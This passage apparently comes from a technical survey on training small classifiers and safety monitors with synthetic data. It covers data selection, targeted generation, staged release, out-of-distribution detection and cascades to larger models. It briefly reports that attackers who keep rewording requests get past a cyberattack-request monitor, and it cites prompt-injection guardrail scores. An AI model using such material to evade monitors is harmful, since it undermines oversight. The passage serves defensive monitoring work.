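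Ba and colleagues tested the method on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used 2,048 real training examples, a probe of 512, and 4,096 synthetic candidates, of which 65% had verified answers. With 128 selected examples, the model solved 87.3% of the test problems, compared with 86.1% for the best rival method and 85.2% for choosing by coverage alone. The lead over the rival was about 13 of 1,024 problems. With 512 selected examples, that lead disappeared, while the lead over coverage alone grew to 3 percentage points.

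Their linear theory explains why coverage alone can mislead. An example's inputs add information, but consistent errors in its labels add bias. Let x be the synthetic data's share of all the information about some feature. If synthetic labels are no noisier than real ones, the benefit is proportional to:

σ²x − η²x²

where σ² is the noise in the labels and η² measures their consistent error. If σ² is 1 and η² is 2, the benefit is greatest at x = 25%, and synthetic data does harm once x passes 50%. If the labels have no consistent error, more synthetic data always helps.

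The method needs about 2,500 labelled real examples, which many teams do not have. It also only selects from what the generator has written, so it cannot choose a discharge letter if the pool has none. If the probe has no discharge letters, those in the pool do not count towards coverage.

A team with a similar amount of real data can instead learn the structure of real inputs. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) trained a planner on 2,500 real tutoring conversations. The planner produces a sequence of moves, such as a student's question followed by a hint, and a language model then writes the words. The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is trained to maximize reward and tends to repeat a few plans.

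The planner's conversations scored 0.57 on a coverage measure, compared with 0.96 for unseen real conversations, 0.17 for reinforcement learning and 0.09 for direct prompting. A classifier trained on the planner's conversations to predict whether a student's confusion was resolved had a macro F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for direct prompting and 0.79 for real conversations. A classifier for detecting conversations that drifted off topic scored 0.89 when trained on real data but 0.50 when trained on the planner's data, barely above the 0.48 from always giving the more common answer. Training directly on real conversations is therefore the better choice for a team that is free to do so.

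### Generating data where the student is weak

A student's own uncertainty can show where it needs more examples. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) used it to choose seeds for the generator. In each round, the student answers a set of questions, and the 1,000 questions whose answers it is least sure of become seeds. The generator writes a new question and answer from each seed, and the student trains again on everything generated so far.

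Across four sets of maths and logic problems, choosing seeds at random took 33% to 100% more data than the best selection method to reach the same accuracy. Choosing seeds by the student's uncertainty worked best overall. Having a large model grade the student's answers was more expensive and worked no better. Two methods that also aimed for varied seeds did little better than random choice, which is further evidence that diversity alone is a poor target.

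The approach works because difficult seeds lead to difficult new questions on average, although the link is weak for any single question. It requires seeds of the right kind that the student is unsure about. If the student were confidently wrong about discharge letters, the generator would not write more questions about them.

In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) look for thinly covered regions. They use the student's embeddings to map the training examples in two or three dimensions, then divide the map into cells. In a cell with few examples, they take two from opposite sides, average their embeddings, and have the student turn the average back into text. A larger model then turns that text into a proper problem.

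The student's accuracy in a region was strongly correlated with the number of training examples there (0.81). This may be partly because unusual problems are also harder. With 500 new examples, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 62.0% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% when the researchers chose seeds at random. The model also scored 35.4% before any of this training, so the examples from random seeds apparently didn't improve its score. With 4,500 examples, it scored 74.6%, compared with 72.3% for random seeds. In one of the other comparisons, random seeds did better.

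The method skips empty cells by design, because most of them don't correspond to a sensible problem. It can therefore add examples to a thin region but cannot find a missing one. For the pharmacy, it might generate more double requests, but it will not produce a message in Polish by averaging two English questions.

### Mixing in real inputs

Even a small number of real inputs can help a student trained on generated data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes monitor on GPT-4o's messages, then on examples from the datasets used to test it. As few as 32 of these examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the monitor. With more, it outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Training on both generated and real examples worked better than training on real examples alone, even with 256 real examples.

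Finding 32 suitable examples can take a lot of reading. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, someone would have to read about 1,600 random conversations to find 16. Reading the monitor's alarms is much faster, since about 53 alarms would contain 16 high-stakes conversations at the detection rates from the earlier example. However, those conversations would only be of kinds the monitor already detects.

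A staged release lets developers collect real inputs before mistakes can do much harm. At the pharmacy, the student could begin by labelling messages in the background while a pharmacist still reads every one. A thousand messages would include about 70 pasted documents and 30 messages in another language, and the pharmacist's ordinary decisions would supply the labels. The developers could retrain the student on most of these messages and keep the latest ones for testing.

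Next, the student could sort messages for one branch. The pharmacist would read everything marked "urgent" straight away, along with a random 5% of the rest. If the student did well, it could start sorting messages for other branches, with new messages added to its training set at regular intervals.

The random 5% matters because retraining only on corrected alarms would leave the student's blind spots in place. It also shows when customers' behaviour changes, although it can easily miss rare kinds of input. Companies that have promised not to read messages need another method, such as training on users' phones, as Google does for Gboard.

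### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A student can avoid some mistakes by abstaining, which means passing an input to someone else instead of answering, but it is hard to know when it should. Low confidence is the easiest signal to use, but a student can be very confident and still wrong about a discharge letter full of alarming words.

Simple rules are a good start. The pharmacy could send every very long message and every message in another language to the pharmacist. If the rules caught all these messages and the pharmacist made no mistakes, the pharmacist would read 100 extra messages per 1,000, and errors would fall from 86 to 43. But rules work only for gaps that somebody has thought of.

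A more general detector measures how far an input's embedding is from the nearest training examples and flags anything beyond a cut-off. A team with only synthetic data has to use it to choose the cut-off. Suppose the pharmacy picks one that flags 5% of unused synthetic messages. The detector may flag 30% of customers' ordinary messages, because they may differ from the synthetic ones in punctuation, spelling or length. The table assumes that it also flags 80% of messages of the missing kinds, and that the student's error rate within each kind is the same for flagged and unflagged messages.

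| Policy | Messages passed to the pharmacist, per 1,000 | Errors left, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers everything | 0 | 86 |
| Rules for length and language | 100 | 43 |
| Detector flags 5% of ordinary messages | 125 | 49 |
| Detector flags 30% of ordinary messages | 350 | 39 |

In the last case, the pharmacist would have to read more than a third of all messages, which would remove much of the reason for having the student. The team would then probably loosen the cut-off, and the detector would miss more of the inputs it was meant to catch.

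Training the detector on strange messages from the generator does not solve the problem. The detector would learn to recognise the strange messages the generator writes on request, which may be quite unlike the ones the generator never produces. Training the detector to separate real messages from synthetic ones could be worse, since it might rely on a trivial difference, such as a final full stop, and flag every customer's message.

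The team can run the detector on a few hundred unlabelled real messages to see how many it flags, then choose a cut-off that produces a manageable number. Someone still has to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged messages to check whether it flags the right ones.

### Passing cases to a larger model

A person cannot review every doubtful case in a service with millions of users, so developers often pass such cases to a larger model, an arrangement called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues used two cut-offs for Google's monitor of cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases where a probe's score falls between the cut-offs, and the probe decides the rest alone.

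Sending 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. None of their techniques did much to stop attackers who keep adjusting their requests until one gets through.

McKenzie and colleagues used their probe to score conversations, passed those with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two models' scores. The combination beat either model alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

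The median suits their test sets because half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. In a service where only 1% are high-stakes, the median conversation is almost certainly harmless. A team that copied the rule would pay for the larger model to review the wrong cases, so it should choose a range around its alarm cut-off instead.

The larger model also has to be better than the student on the cases it receives. On JPMorgan's real test messages, a prompted GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.45 for off-topic questions and 0.73 for prompt injection, compared with 0.66 and 0.92 for the small guardrails. These scores are averages, so GPT-5.2 might still have done better on unusual messages. *Fence* suggests passing highly ambiguous or adversarial cases to a larger model or a person. A larger model can often interpret a discharge letter correctly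 even if it would rarely generate one as a training example. But if it also labelled the student's training data, the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

A cascade that relies on the student's scores misses inputs that the student gets confidently wrong. One remedy is to also send the larger model a small random sample of the confident cases. In the earlier example with a million conversations, a random 10,000 of those that raised no alarm would include about 58 high-stakes ones. People could review the cases where the two models disagree and add them to the student's training data.
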